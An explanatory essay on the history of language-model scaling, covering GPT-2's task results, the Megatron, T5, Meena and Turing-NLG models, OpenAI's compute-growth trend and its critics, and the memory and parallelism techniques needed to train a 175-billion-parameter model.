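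Predictions of how well larger models would answer factual questions depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. GPT-2 answered 5.3 times as many correctly as the smallest model, which puts the smallest at about 0.8%. If the trend is log-linear, each tenfold increase in size adds about three points, and reaching 30% would take a model some 500 million times larger than GPT-2, which is too large to build. If the score instead keeps multiplying, as it would under a power law, a model 22 times larger, with about 33 billion parameters, would be enough. Both curves fit the scores of the smallest and largest models. OpenAI's measurements up to February 2019 could not rule out the log-linear curve, or a third possibility in which the score levelled off at 6%.

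So the evidence that larger models would be useful was much weaker than the evidence that their loss would keep falling. The task results were good evidence that a model can pick up recognisable tasks from ordinary text, and the effect of "TL;DR:" is hard to explain any other way. But they were not evidence that performance on the weak tasks would ever become good enough to use. In the paper, OpenAI itself judged GPT-2's zero-shot performance to be "still far from use-able" in practice. Fine-tuning was the more obvious route to a product, since it had worked for GPT-1, but OpenAI had not yet tried it thoroughly on GPT-2. It was also unclear which tasks would improve first. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) later argued that it is typically hard to predict the specific abilities of such models, even though their loss is predictable.

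OpenAI's staff expected improvement anyway. David Luan, its vice-president of engineering, told Vincent that the next step was simply to give GPT-2 more data. The company at first released only the smallest model, for fear that people would use the larger ones to produce deceptive or abusive text. MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) reports that Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, expected the technology to be mature enough for propaganda in "one or two years". The concern was GPT-2's fluency, which was its real strength. On familiar topics about half its samples were reasonable, although it sometimes described fires burning under water. Withholding the larger models shows that OpenAI took further progress seriously, but it isn't additional experimental evidence. In August 2019 OpenAI wrote that the problems of large models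 would "grow, rather than diminish", and noted that NVIDIA had already trained a version of GPT-2 with 8.3 billion parameters.

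## Large models from NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft

Companies other than OpenAI announced four large language models between the summer of 2019 and February 2020. If GPT-2's gains had depended on something peculiar to OpenAI's code or its collection of web pages, they should have faded when other engineers scaled up with their own code and data. NVIDIA's model, described in *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019), came first and had 8.3 billion parameters. Google followed in October 2019 with T5, described in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019), and in January 2020 with the chatbot Meena, described in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020). A month later, Microsoft announced the largest of the four in *Turing-NLG*.

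| Model | Parameters | Training text | Tokens processed | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 8.3 billion | 174 GB of web pages, news and Wikipedia | 157 billion | 91 PF-days |
| T5 | 11 billion | 750 GB of web pages | 1 trillion | about 380 PF-days |
| Meena | 2.6 billion | 341 GB of social media conversations | 10 trillion | 900 to 1,800 PF-days |
| Turing-NLG | 17 billion | Same type as Megatron-LM | 157 billion | 186 PF-days |

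The compute figures follow from C ≈ 6ND, adjusted for Google's T5 and Meena. Each of these models has an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that generates the output, so no token passes through every parameter. This halves the total for T5. Nearly all of Meena's parameters are in its decoder, and the range given for Meena covers different assumptions about how much of the text passed through the decoder.

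### Loss from 355 million to 17 billion parameters

Megatron-LM provides the cleanest test of the effect of model size. NVIDIA trained models with 355 million, 2.5 billion and 8.3 billion parameters on the same text for 300,000 steps each, a little over four passes through the data. Microsoft copied these settings for Turing-NLG to make the results comparable, so it can be treated as a rough fourth member of the series.

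The exponent implied by two models is

$$\alpha = -\frac{\ln(L_2/L_1)}{\ln(N_2/N_1)}.$$

Megatron's smallest model has a perplexity of 19.31 on WikiText-103 and the next larger one has 12.76, which correspond to losses of 2.96 and 2.55 nats per word. The larger model has 7.04 times the parameters and 0.860 times the loss, so α = −ln(0.860)/ln(7.04) = 0.077. The table repeats this calculation for each increase in model size.

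| Parameters | Perplexity | Loss | Loss ratio | Implied exponent | LAMBADA | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 19.31 | 2.96 | | | 45.2% | 443 |
| 2.5 billion | 12.76 | 2.55 | 0.860 | 0.077 | 61.7% | 63 |
| 8.3 billion | 10.81 | 2.38 | 0.935 | 0.056 | 66.5% | 19 |
| 17 billion (Turing-NLG) | 10.21 | 2.32 | 0.976 | 0.034 | 68.0% | 9 |

The 8.3-billion-parameter model easily beat the previous records of 15.8 perplexity on WikiText-103 and 63.2% accuracy on LAMBADA, and Turing-NLG then beat both of its scores. But the returns from adding parameters appear to shrink. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by 5.2% at the first exponent, 0.077, but by only 2.3% at the last, 0.034. The choice of exponent made a large difference for anyone planning a 175-billion-parameter model in February 2020. Extending the line from Turing-NLG gives a perplexity of about 7.0 with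 the first exponent and about 8.6 with the last.

The decline is hard to take at face value because all four models processed the same number of tokens, so the larger ones had far fewer per parameter. In the formula of Rosenfeld and colleagues, only the model-size term shrinks if the data stays fixed, so an exponent calculated from the total loss has to fall even if that term follows a perfect power law. Fitting the formula to Megatron's three losses, with the data term and the floor combined into one constant, gives a constant of 1.94 nats and a predicted perplexity of 10.0 for a 17-billion-parameter model. Microsoft measured 10.2, which is close but slightly worse. Only this fourth point tests the fit, because a curve with three adjustable numbers can always match three points. The fit can't determine how much of the 1.94 nats comes from a shortage of data, which more text would fix, and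 how much is an irreducible floor.

The largest models had probably not finished learning either. NVIDIA's post *MegatronLM* reports that the validation perplexity of the 8.3-billion-parameter model was still dropping when training ended. Microsoft planned to decay Turing-NLG's learning rate over 500,000 steps but stopped training after 300,000, when the rate was still about a third of its peak, whereas NVIDIA's decay schedule ended when its training did. Cutting the decay short usually leaves the loss somewhat higher, which would make the gain from the last increase in model size look smaller than it was.

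The last step is the shortest and barely doubles the model size, so small errors in perplexity have a large effect on the exponent. If Turing-NLG's perplexity were off by 0.1 in either direction, the exponent could be anywhere from 0.028 to 0.040. Errors of that size are plausible, since NVIDIA's post reports a perplexity of 12.68 for the 2.5-billion-parameter model and the paper reports 12.76 for the same model.

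Tokenization can make a much larger difference. NVIDIA's test text contains 245,566 words, which its tokenizer splits into 270,329 tokens. NVIDIA divided the total loss by the number of words, to match earlier work. Dividing by the number of tokens would lower the perplexity from 10.81 to 8.69 for the same predictions. The ratio between two models' losses stays the same if both teams count in the same way, and the last exponent is based on the assumption that Microsoft counted as NVIDIA did. Meena's perplexity of 10.2 is not comparable with Turing-NLG's identical figure, because Meena's is per token, with a vocabulary of only about 8,000 entries, and was measured on social media conversations.

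Differences in training data make comparisons with GPT-2 just as unreliable. Megatron's 355-million-parameter model did better on WikiText-103 than the 762-million-parameter GPT-2 model, which had a perplexity of 22.1. NVIDIA had trained on Wikipedia, with the test articles removed, while OpenAI had excluded Wikipedia. Training on Wikipedia therefore accounts for part of the record that NVIDIA's largest model set. LAMBADA scores are hard to compare for a different reason, because OpenAI raised GPT-2's score by filtering out common words that rarely end a passage, and NVIDIA and Microsoft did not.

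The four models are good evidence that loss kept falling up to 17 billion parameters, but they are a weak basis for predicting how fast it would fall in larger models.

### Size and fine-tuned scores

T5 was trained at more sizes than the other three models, but its results measure something different. Raffel and colleagues trained it to fill in missing stretches of text, then fine-tuned it on each task. The table shows their results on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests; SQuAD, a set of questions about passages; news summaries, scored by overlapping word pairs; and translation from English.

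| Parameters | SuperGLUE | SQuAD (exact match) | Summaries (ROUGE-2) | German (BLEU) | Romanian (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 63.3 | 79.1 | 19.6 | 26.7 | 26.8 |
| 220 million | 76.2 | 85.4 | 20.3 | 30.9 | 28.0 |
| 770 million | 82.3 | 86.7 | 20.7 | 32.0 | 28.1 |
| 2.8 billion | 86.4 | 88.5 | 21.0 | 31.8 | 28.2 |
| 11 billion | 88.9 | 91.3 | 21.6 | 32.1 | 28.1 |
| Previous best | 84.6 | 90.1 | 20.3 | 33.8 | 38.5 |

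T5 set records on 18 of 24 tasks. Raffel and colleagues called the increase to 11 billion parameters the most important ingredient in their best results. Each step up in model size multiplied the parameters by between 3.5 and 3.9, and successive steps raised the SuperGLUE score by 12.9, 6.1, 4.1 and 2.5 points. The gains shrank here too, but people score 89.8 on this benchmark, so there was little left to gain. A harder test might have shown a different pattern.

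Increasing T5's size barely improved its translation, although there was plenty of room for improvement. When the model grew 50-fold, from 220 million to 11 billion parameters, its Romanian score rose by 0.1 and stayed ten points below the record. Raffel and colleagues had pre-trained T5 only on English and suggested that scale together with English text might not be enough. Their October 2019 result was a clear counterexample to the idea that size makes up for missing data.

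Raffel and colleagues also checked how much of T5's success was due to factors other than size. Training their original 220-million-parameter model on about 30 times as many tokens raised its SuperGLUE score on validation data from 71.4 to 73.9. Adding their improvements to the training method raised it to 75.6. On SQuAD, the better method raised the score slightly more than the extra tokens did. Even the comparison between T5 models of different sizes isn't perfectly controlled, because the team changed the mix of labelled and unlabelled text with size and made the two largest models wider but not deeper.

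NVIDIA's paper reports a related result for BERT, a 2018 Google model that also learns by filling in missing words. Earlier researchers had found that BERT got worse when they enlarged it beyond 336 million parameters. Shoeybi and colleagues fixed this by changing the order of two operations inside each layer, which showed that the problem was the model's design and not its size. With the new order, accuracy on RACE, a reading test taken from English exams for Chinese schoolchildren, rose from 83.0% at 336 million parameters to 87.3% at 1.3 billion and 89.5% at 3.9 billion.

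### A chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters

Adiwardana and colleagues asked whether enlarging a single neural network could produce good conversation, or whether the network had to be combined with hand-built components, as in most chatbots. They believed their chatbot, Meena, had settled the question by showing that a larger network was enough. Human judges rated whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 79% across the two measures, compared with 56% for the established chatbots Mitsuku and Cleverbot and 86% for people.

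The Meena results are weaker evidence about size than they appear. Adiwardana and colleagues trained many versions of the model, but they varied the number of layers, the training time and the architecture together, and reported no series in which only size changed. Replacing the standard transformer with a variant, the Evolved Transformer, lowered the perplexity from 10.7 to 10.2 after the same number of steps. That is a 2.0% drop in loss, close to the 2.4% difference between Turing-NLG and a Megatron model half its size. The network alone scored 72%, and the last seven points came from adjusting how the program chose its words and from a small hand-built rule that threw out repetitive replies.

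Meena also went through its 61 billion tokens of training text 164 times. It overfit, meaning that it got better on the training text while getting worse on new text. Adiwardana and colleagues took this as a sign that a model of this size had surprisingly large capacity, though overfitting is less surprising after so many passes.

### How independent the tests were

Together, the four models rule out the idea that scaling was peculiar to OpenAI. Google used its own TPU chips and software, and its models differed from GPT-2 in structure, training text and, in T5's case, the training task. Microsoft built Turing-NLG partly with NVIDIA's Megatron software and deliberately copied NVIDIA's settings, which makes it weaker as a separate test but more useful for estimating a scaling exponent.

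None of the four projects measured few-shot performance. Microsoft came closest, showing Turing-NLG answering questions without a supporting passage and observing that a larger model needs fewer labelled examples to learn a task. After training on a few thousand examples of direct question answering, Turing-NLG beat an older LSTM system trained on several passes through the full set of at most 100,000. But the LSTM was a different kind of model, not a smaller transformer, and fine-tuning on a few thousand examples is very different from giving a model ten in a prompt.

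### Why they stopped short of 100 billion

GPT-3 is a dense model, meaning that every parameter is used to process every token. Before GPT-3, no company had announced a dense language model with more than 100 billion parameters. None of these papers and posts gives a reason for not building one, but they show what each company had available and what it was trying to do.

By the lower estimate, Google could have trained a 100-billion-parameter model on about 130 billion tokens with the compute it used for Meena, which trained for 30 days on 2,048 TPU cores. Google had also split T5 across many chips, so it could train models too large to fit on one. Raffel and colleagues thought scaling up might continue to be promising, but advocated research into models that need less compute, including through conditional computation, in which only part of a network runs for each input. They also hoped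 to get good results without first training on a trillion tokens.

NVIDIA wanted to show what its hardware could do. It concluded in its post that increasingly large transformers "can demonstrably improve performance", and Shoeybi and colleagues called further scaling a promising direction. They noted that models beyond 16 billion parameters would not fit in the memory of one of NVIDIA's 16-GPU servers, so the software would need another way to divide the work. In *Training Multi-Billion Parameter Language Models Using Megatron*, a talk at a chip conference in August 2020, Shoeybi (2020) said that larger models with more data were more accurate "in almost all cases".

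Microsoft is the hardest case to explain. It had observed that larger models, trained on more varied text, did better across many tasks, and it argued that sharing one large model was more efficient than training a new one for each task. On the day it announced Turing-NLG, it released software that made it possible to train models with 100 billion parameters, according to Microsoft's *ZeRO & DeepSpeed*. In *ZeRO*, the paper behind that software, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) report speed tests with models of up to 170 billion parameters on 400 GPUs. They aimed for about 100 billion because a trillion-parameter model could take more than a year to train. At the 15 petaflop/s they measured, a 100-billion-parameter model would have taken about ten weeks to process as many tokens as Turing-NLG did. They ran models of this size only long enough to measure speed and memory use.

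The published scores gave a cautious manager some reason to stop scaling. Turing-NLG used twice the compute of Megatron's largest model and scored 1.5 points higher on LAMBADA. Microsoft could also bet on size through its investment in OpenAI, where Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on a cluster that Microsoft provided.

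## Projecting from the growth of training compute

GPT-3 took two to four times as much compute as Google's Meena, and any successor would need still more. OpenAI had argued since 2018 that such growth was likely to continue. In May of that year, its blog post *AI and Compute* (OpenAI, 2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That is roughly a tenfold increase every year, and more than 300,000-fold over the whole period. If compute had doubled every two years, the rate usually given for Moore's law, it would have grown only sevenfold.

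### How OpenAI measured the trend

In OpenAI's post, the chart *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* shows 15 well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time and whose developers had published enough detail to estimate how much. AlexNet was the image classifier that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012. AlphaGo Zero was a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

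OpenAI estimated training compute in two ways, and used both where it could. If a paper described the network fully, OpenAI counted the operations per training example, by the same reasoning as in C ≈ 6ND, and multiplied by the number of examples and the number of passes through them. Otherwise it multiplied the number of GPUs by their peak speed and by the training time, usually assuming that the GPUs ran at a third of that speed. For AlexNet, counting operations gave 0.0054 PF-days and GPU time gave 0.0058.

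| System | Year | Task | Training compute (PF-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | Image classification | 0.005 to 0.006 |
| Seq2Seq | 2014 | Translation | 0.09 |
| ResNet | 2015 | Image classification | 0.12 |
| Neural architecture search | 2016 | Designing image classifiers | 22 to 31 |
| Google's translation system | 2016 | Translation | 79 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | Go | 1,860 |

OpenAI aimed to estimate training compute within a factor of two or three, though some estimates were rougher. For Google's translation system, it started from a run on 96 GPUs and multiplied by about 32, because the production model had used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but had gone through it once instead of ten times. Errors of this kind hardly change the doubling time. If the AlexNet estimate were too low by a factor of three and the AlphaGo Zero estimate too high by the same factor, the doubling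 time would be 4.1 months.

Most of the growth came from using more chips. Between 2012 and 2014 a typical large run used one to eight GPUs, and over the next two years it used 10 to 100, each about five times as fast as before. By 2017 a few methods could use far more chips at once. OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers' success in running more chips in parallel and their willingness to pay for them.

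In November 2019 OpenAI added estimates going back to 1959. Until 2012, compute had doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's law, and the booms and slumps in enthusiasm for AI had made little difference. The older estimates are only meant to be right within a factor of ten, but that is accurate enough to show the trend over half a century. The addendum showed how unusual the growth since 2012 had been, but also gave a reason for caution about projecting it forward. A trend that had lasted five decades had become seven times faster, and the new trend was only a few years old.

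### From the trend to a larger language model

OpenAI did not propose a large language model in the post. Getting from its chart to GPT-3 takes four premises:

1. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about tenfold a year.
2. Somebody can go on paying for that growth.
3. Language models can make use of the compute.
4. The results will be worth the money.

The chart is direct evidence only of past growth. OpenAI argued separately that spending could keep rising. The hardware behind the largest runs had cost single-digit millions of dollars, and most neural-network compute still went to running finished models, so companies could buy or repurpose many more chips for training. The world spent a trillion dollars a year on computer hardware, so OpenAI thought absolute limits were far away. But at the historical rate of tenfold growth per year, going from $5 million to $1 trillion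 would take only a little over five years, or somewhat longer if chips got cheaper.

Some of the biggest runs on the chart were poor evidence that language models could make use of that much compute. Neural architecture search trained 12,800 small networks to find a good design, and each of them used about 0.0017 PF-days, a third of what AlexNet took. AlphaGo Zero generated its own training data by playing millions of games against itself, while a language model needs text that people have written. OpenAI claimed only that the new methods had raised the limits "at least for some applications". It left the transformer off the chart and listed it in an appendix, at 0.089 PF-days, among results that had needed only modest compute.

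The chart doesn't show performance either. OpenAI wrote that within many fields more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance". Baidu's learning curves made that plausible, although they showed how error changed with the amount of training data, not with compute. No published results showed how a language model's loss depended on compute until January 2020.

### Carey's limit on spending

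Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out how soon the trend would become unaffordable. The time left is

$$t = \frac{\log_{10}(S_{\max}/S_0)}{g-h},$$

where $S_0$ is what the largest experiment costs now and $S_{\max}$ is the most that anyone would spend on one. The rate g is the number of tenfold increases in compute per year, about 1.03 with the 3.5-month doubling time that OpenAI first published. The rate h is the number of tenfold falls in the price of compute per year, which Carey put between 0.08 and 0.25.

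Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including preliminary runs. Carey set the spending ceiling at $20 billion for a company, about a year's research and development budget at Amazon or Google, and at $200 billion for the US government, which is 1% of GDP and comparable to the Manhattan Project at its peak. By the formula, a company would reach its ceiling in 3.5 to 4.2 years and the government in 4.5 to 5.5. (Carey's published figures are a few months longer because Carey treated 0.97 years per tenfold increase as 0.97 increases per year, but this does not affect the argument.) Specialised chips that made compute another thousand times cheaper would add three or four years, so Carey concluded that the trend could last 3.5 to 10 years at most. It could end sooner if AI turned out less profitable than people hoped.

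Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that OpenAI expected five more years of growth with existing hardware technology. Carey called this a bold prediction, because by then companies would no longer be able to keep up with that growth.

Carey's objection to the trend left plenty of room for GPT-3. The $20 billion ceiling would allow 2,000 times the spending on AlphaGo Zero, and GPT-3 used about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

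### Garfinkel's pessimistic reading

Brockman had also used the trend to argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, might be near. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, a guest post for the research group AI Impacts, replied that the same data could just as easily support the opposite conclusion. AI's progress up to 2018 was already known, so if compute had grown much faster than people had assumed, each increase must have produced less progress than they had assumed. Growth that fast would also end sooner. Progress should therefore slow before long, and at a disappointing level.

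Garfinkel considered this the natural reading, because people in other fields see fast-rising inputs as a bad sign. In drug development, for example, research spending had grown exponentially while new drugs had kept appearing at about the same rate. Anyone who wanted to treat AI differently needed to give a clear reason.

Carey compared the trend with the human brain. The median estimate of the compute needed to simulate a brain for 18 years was about 7 million PF-days, which the trend would reach within 3.5 years. A forum post, *On AI and Compute*, offered this as a possible answer to Garfinkel, since compute might overtake the brain before the money ran out. But the estimates Carey drew on range from 200 PF-days to 70 trillion PF-days. AlphaGo Zero had already used more compute than the lowest estimate, and it could only play Go. The comparison also assumes an algorithm that learns as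 efficiently as a person, which nobody had.

Garfinkel's main point, that fast growth in an input is no evidence of high returns, holds regardless of any claim about the brain. But it concerned AI as a whole, at the largest scale in use. Language models in 2018 were far below that scale. GPT-1 had used 0.96 PF-days, so its successors could use up to 1,900 times as much compute before they matched AlphaGo Zero.

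### Projecting to GPT-3

AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017, 31 months before GPT-3. At one doubling every 3.4 months, the largest run of May 2020 should have used

$$1{,}860 \times 2^{31/3.4} \approx 1{,}030{,}000 \text{ PF-days}.$$

GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, so the projection is about 280 times too high. From AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3, training compute grew at a rate that doubles it every 32 months, which is slower than Moore's law.

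Cost explains much of the gap between the projection and what happened. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero's final training run cost around $3 million. Under Carey's range of assumptions about falling prices, the projected run would have cost between $0.4 billion and $1 billion in 2020, before any preliminary experiments. Microsoft's whole investment in OpenAI was $1 billion. Part of the earlier growth also came from a change that could happen only once. Researchers needed new methods and a few million dollars to go from a few GPUs to thousands of chips, but after that a tenfold increase in compute cost nearly ten times as much.

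The same doubling time gives a very different answer if the projection starts from a language system:

| Starting point | PF-days at the start | Projection for May 2020 | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 1,860 | 1,030,000 | 280 times too high |
| Transformer, June 2017 | 0.089 | 112 | 33 times too low |
| GPT-1, June 2018 | 0.96 | 104 | 35 times too low |

From GPT-1 to GPT-3, OpenAI's compute doubled every 1.9 months, much faster than the trend. This was possible because DeepMind had already shown that a company would use compute on this scale for one system. The projection failed, but the case for more compute survived because OpenAI only had to use about twice as much compute on text as DeepMind had used on Go. The figures for GPT-1 and AlphaGo Zero were both public by June 2018, and the gap between them was better evidence that GPT-3 would be affordable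 than the slope of OpenAI's line.

### Compute growth since 2020

Training compute has kept growing quickly, but more slowly than from 2012 to 2017. *Trends in AI*, by the research group Epoch AI (updated November 2026), reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, compute grows about 3,000-fold in five years. At the earlier doubling time of 3.4 months, it would grow 200,000-fold. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5×10²⁶ operations, or 5.8 million PF-days, 1,600 times the compute used to train GPT-3.

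Carey's assumption about prices has held up. Epoch AI finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, a rate that gives a tenfold gain in about six years. Carey also assumed that a large technology company could devote at most about $20 billion a year to research, and that ceiling has held up less well. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026, though that covers far more than one training run.

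The limits Carey described have moved but not disappeared. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that the top laboratories have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute by taking a larger share of it. Once that share is large, they can grow only as fast as the supply. Yearly investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion, the sum OpenAI cited in 2018 for all the world's computer hardware.

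Counting operations also leaves out improvements in how well developers use them. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. That gain was small beside the 300,000-fold growth in compute for the largest training runs. More recent estimates put the contributions of efficiency and compute growth closer to equal. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Combined with a fivefold yearly increase in compute, that makes a 30-fold yearly gain, and efficiency accounts for slightly more than half of it on a logarithmic scale.

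Jared Kaplan, the first author of OpenAI's scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all consume it, as 机器之心 explains in a Chinese account of the statement, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

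Epoch AI, by contrast, says that scale dominates progress. The disagreement is partly about what to count, since a laboratory that finds better algorithms by running thousands of experiments is also using compute. Some algorithmic gains also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM widened as they added compute. Anthropic's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is 1.16 million PF-days, slightly more than the largest run projected for May 2020 from the 2018 trend.

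## Whether a hundred-billion-parameter model could be trained

A company that could pay for GPT-3's compute also needed a way to train one model on thousands of GPUs. By early 2020 engineers had published several methods for this, with measured speeds, and could calculate in advance most of what a 175-billion-parameter model would need. But the largest dense language model announced by then, Microsoft's Turing-NLG, was a tenth of that size.

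### Sixteen bytes per parameter

Training GPT-3 takes eight times the 350 gigabytes of memory that its parameters occupy. Most developers of large models used Adam, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. (A gradient measures how the loss would change if the parameter changed slightly.) They also trained in mixed precision, doing most of the arithmetic with fast 16-bit numbers but keeping 32-bit copies of the parameters, because 16-bit numbers would round away many small updates. Rajbhandari and colleagues added up this memory in October 2019, and the last column applies their count to GPT-3.

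| Stored for each parameter | Bytes | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter, 16-bit | 2 | 350 GB |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 | 350 GB |
| Parameter, 32-bit copy | 4 | 700 GB |
| Average of recent gradients | 4 | 700 GB |
| Average of their squares | 4 | 700 GB |
| Total | 16 | 2,800 GB |

The largest common GPU, NVIDIA's V100, had 32 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 88 of them just to hold these numbers. GPT-2 was already near the limit for one GPU. Its parameters took up only 3 gigabytes, but training it needed at least 24. In tests by Rajbhandari and colleagues, a model of that size ran out of memory.

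Training also produces activations, the intermediate results of each layer, which the backward pass needs. Engineers stored a few of them and recomputed the rest. This saves nearly all of the memory for activations, but repeating the forward pass increases the arithmetic by a third, from six operations per parameter and token to eight.

### Splitting one model over many GPUs

The simplest way to use many GPUs is data parallelism. Each GPU holds a complete copy of the model and processes its share of the batch. The GPUs then average their gradients and make the same update. They communicate only once per update, so this works efficiently on large clusters, but it saves no memory.

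Engineers could fit a larger model by splitting each layer across several GPUs. Most of a layer's work is multiplying by large matrices, and each GPU can do part of a multiplication. Google's *Mesh-TensorFlow* (2018), a language for describing such splits, had already made it possible to train transformers with 5 billion parameters on up to 512 processor cores. NVIDIA's *Megatron-LM* split layers with a few additions to ordinary code. One half of a transformer layer multiplies the data by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. NVIDIA's engineers divided the first matrix by columns, so each GPU can apply the nonlinear function to its own results without waiting for the others. They divided the second by rows, so each GPU can multiply those results by its part of the second matrix, and the GPUs add up their results only at the end. The other half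 of the layer, attention, consists of separate units called heads, which can be divided among the GPUs. The GPUs exchange results four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass.

A single V100 GPU training a model with 1.2 billion parameters sustained 39 teraflop/s (trillion operations a second), 30% of its theoretical peak. For the 8.3-billion-parameter model, NVIDIA split each copy over eight GPUs and ran 64 copies. The 512 GPUs sustained 15.1 petaflop/s, or 29.5 teraflop/s each, which is 76% of the single GPU's speed.

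This worked because the GPUs that shared a copy were in the same server. Each link carried 300 gigabytes a second within a server but only 12.5 between servers. When Rajbhandari and colleagues used NVIDIA's software to split a 40-billion-parameter model across servers, each GPU ran at only about 5 teraflop/s. A server with 16 V100s has 512 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for 32 billion parameters at 16 bytes each, but in practice it could hold about 20 billion.

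A network can also be split by depth, with the first few layers on one GPU, the next few on another and so on. The GPUs then pass on only the results at the boundaries, which takes much less communication. But *torchgpipe* (2020), a paper on software of this kind, points out that GPUs with later layers must wait for those with earlier ones. If eight GPUs handle one batch in this way, each works an eighth of the time. Google's *GPipe* (2018) reduced the waiting by cutting the batch into smaller pieces, so that the first GPU can start on the second piece while the next GPU works on the first. With K GPUs and M pieces of equal size, a pass takes M + K − 1 turns and each GPU works for M of them:

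$$\text{share of time at work} = \frac{M}{M+K-1}$$

For 8 GPUs and 32 pieces, this is 82%. Google reported that speed rose almost in proportion to the number of devices.

GPipe also requires each layer to fit on one device, a limit that *Towards a Scalable and Distributed Infrastructure for Deep Learning Applications* (2020) mentions in its comparison of such tools. GPT-3 has 96 layers of about 1.8 billion parameters each. At 16 bytes per parameter, one layer takes up 29 of a V100's 32 gigabytes, which leaves almost no room for activations. This is probably one reason Brown and colleagues split the model both within layers and between them. For example, if they had divided each layer over 16 GPUs and the stack of layers into eight parts, each copy of the model would have occupied 128 GPUs, with 22 gigabytes of stored numbers on each.

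### ZeRO

Rajbhandari and colleagues took a different approach, called ZeRO. Data parallelism with 64 copies of a model stores the same numbers 64 times, although each GPU needs most of them only briefly. ZeRO divides the numbers among the copies in up to three stages. In stage 1, each GPU updates one slice of the parameters and stores the 32-bit numbers for only that slice. Stage 2 divides the gradients in the same way. Neither stage needs more communication than ordinary data parallelism. Stage 3 also divides the 16-bit parameters. Each GPU then has to fetch a layer's parameters from the others when it reaches that layer, which raises communication by half.

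With $N_m$ GPUs sharing each copy and $N_d$ copies, a model with N parameters needs this many bytes per GPU at stage 1:

$$\frac{1}{N_m}\left(4N + \frac{12N}{N_d}\right)$$

The table applies their formulas to 175 billion parameters on 1,024 GPUs.

| Arrangement | Memory per GPU |
|---|---|
| Full copy on every GPU | 2,800 GB |
| Each copy split over the 16 GPUs of a server | 175 GB |
| Same split, with ZeRO stage 1 | 46 GB |
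| Same split, with ZeRO stage 2 | 24 GB |
| ZeRO stage 3 | 2.7 GB |

Microsoft released only stage 1 in February 2020, and with it GPT-3 would have needed 46 gigabytes per GPU, too much to fit. The largest model in the October 2019 tests had 100 billion parameters. Tests with 170 billion, which used stage 2, appeared in a revision of the paper in May 2020, the same month as GPT-3. The revision reports 15 petaflop/s on 400 V100s, or about 38 teraflop/s each. So an outsider in February could see that a model of GPT-3's size was feasible, but would have had to write or adapt some of the software.

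### The gradient noise scale

Splitting a model spreads one copy across perhaps a hundred GPUs. Using thousands means running many copies, each with its own share of the batch, so the extra GPUs would have been useless if large batches had not helped train language models.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, looked for a way to predict how large a batch can usefully be. Each update follows a gradient estimated from one batch. With a small batch the estimate is mostly noise, so averaging over twice as many examples makes the update much better. With a very large batch the estimate is already nearly exact, and doubling the batch uses twice the compute for almost no benefit. The change comes at about the point where noise and signal are equal, which the three researchers estimated with the gradient noise scale:

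$$B_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}$$

Here G is the true gradient, averaged over all the data, and tr(Σ) is the total variance of the gradient across examples. A developer can measure both during an ordinary training run, with almost no extra computation, by comparing the size of the gradients before and after the GPUs average them.

Their theory also predicts how much extra data it takes to train faster. If B is the batch size and $B_{\text{crit}}$ the critical batch size, reaching a given loss takes $1 + B_{\text{crit}}/B$ times the minimum number of updates and $1 + B/B_{\text{crit}}$ times the minimum amount of data. At the critical size, both are twice the minimum. A batch a tenth of the critical size needs only 10% more data than the minimum, but 11 times the minimum number of updates. A batch ten times the critical size needs only 10% more updates than the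 minimum, but 11 times the minimum amount of data.

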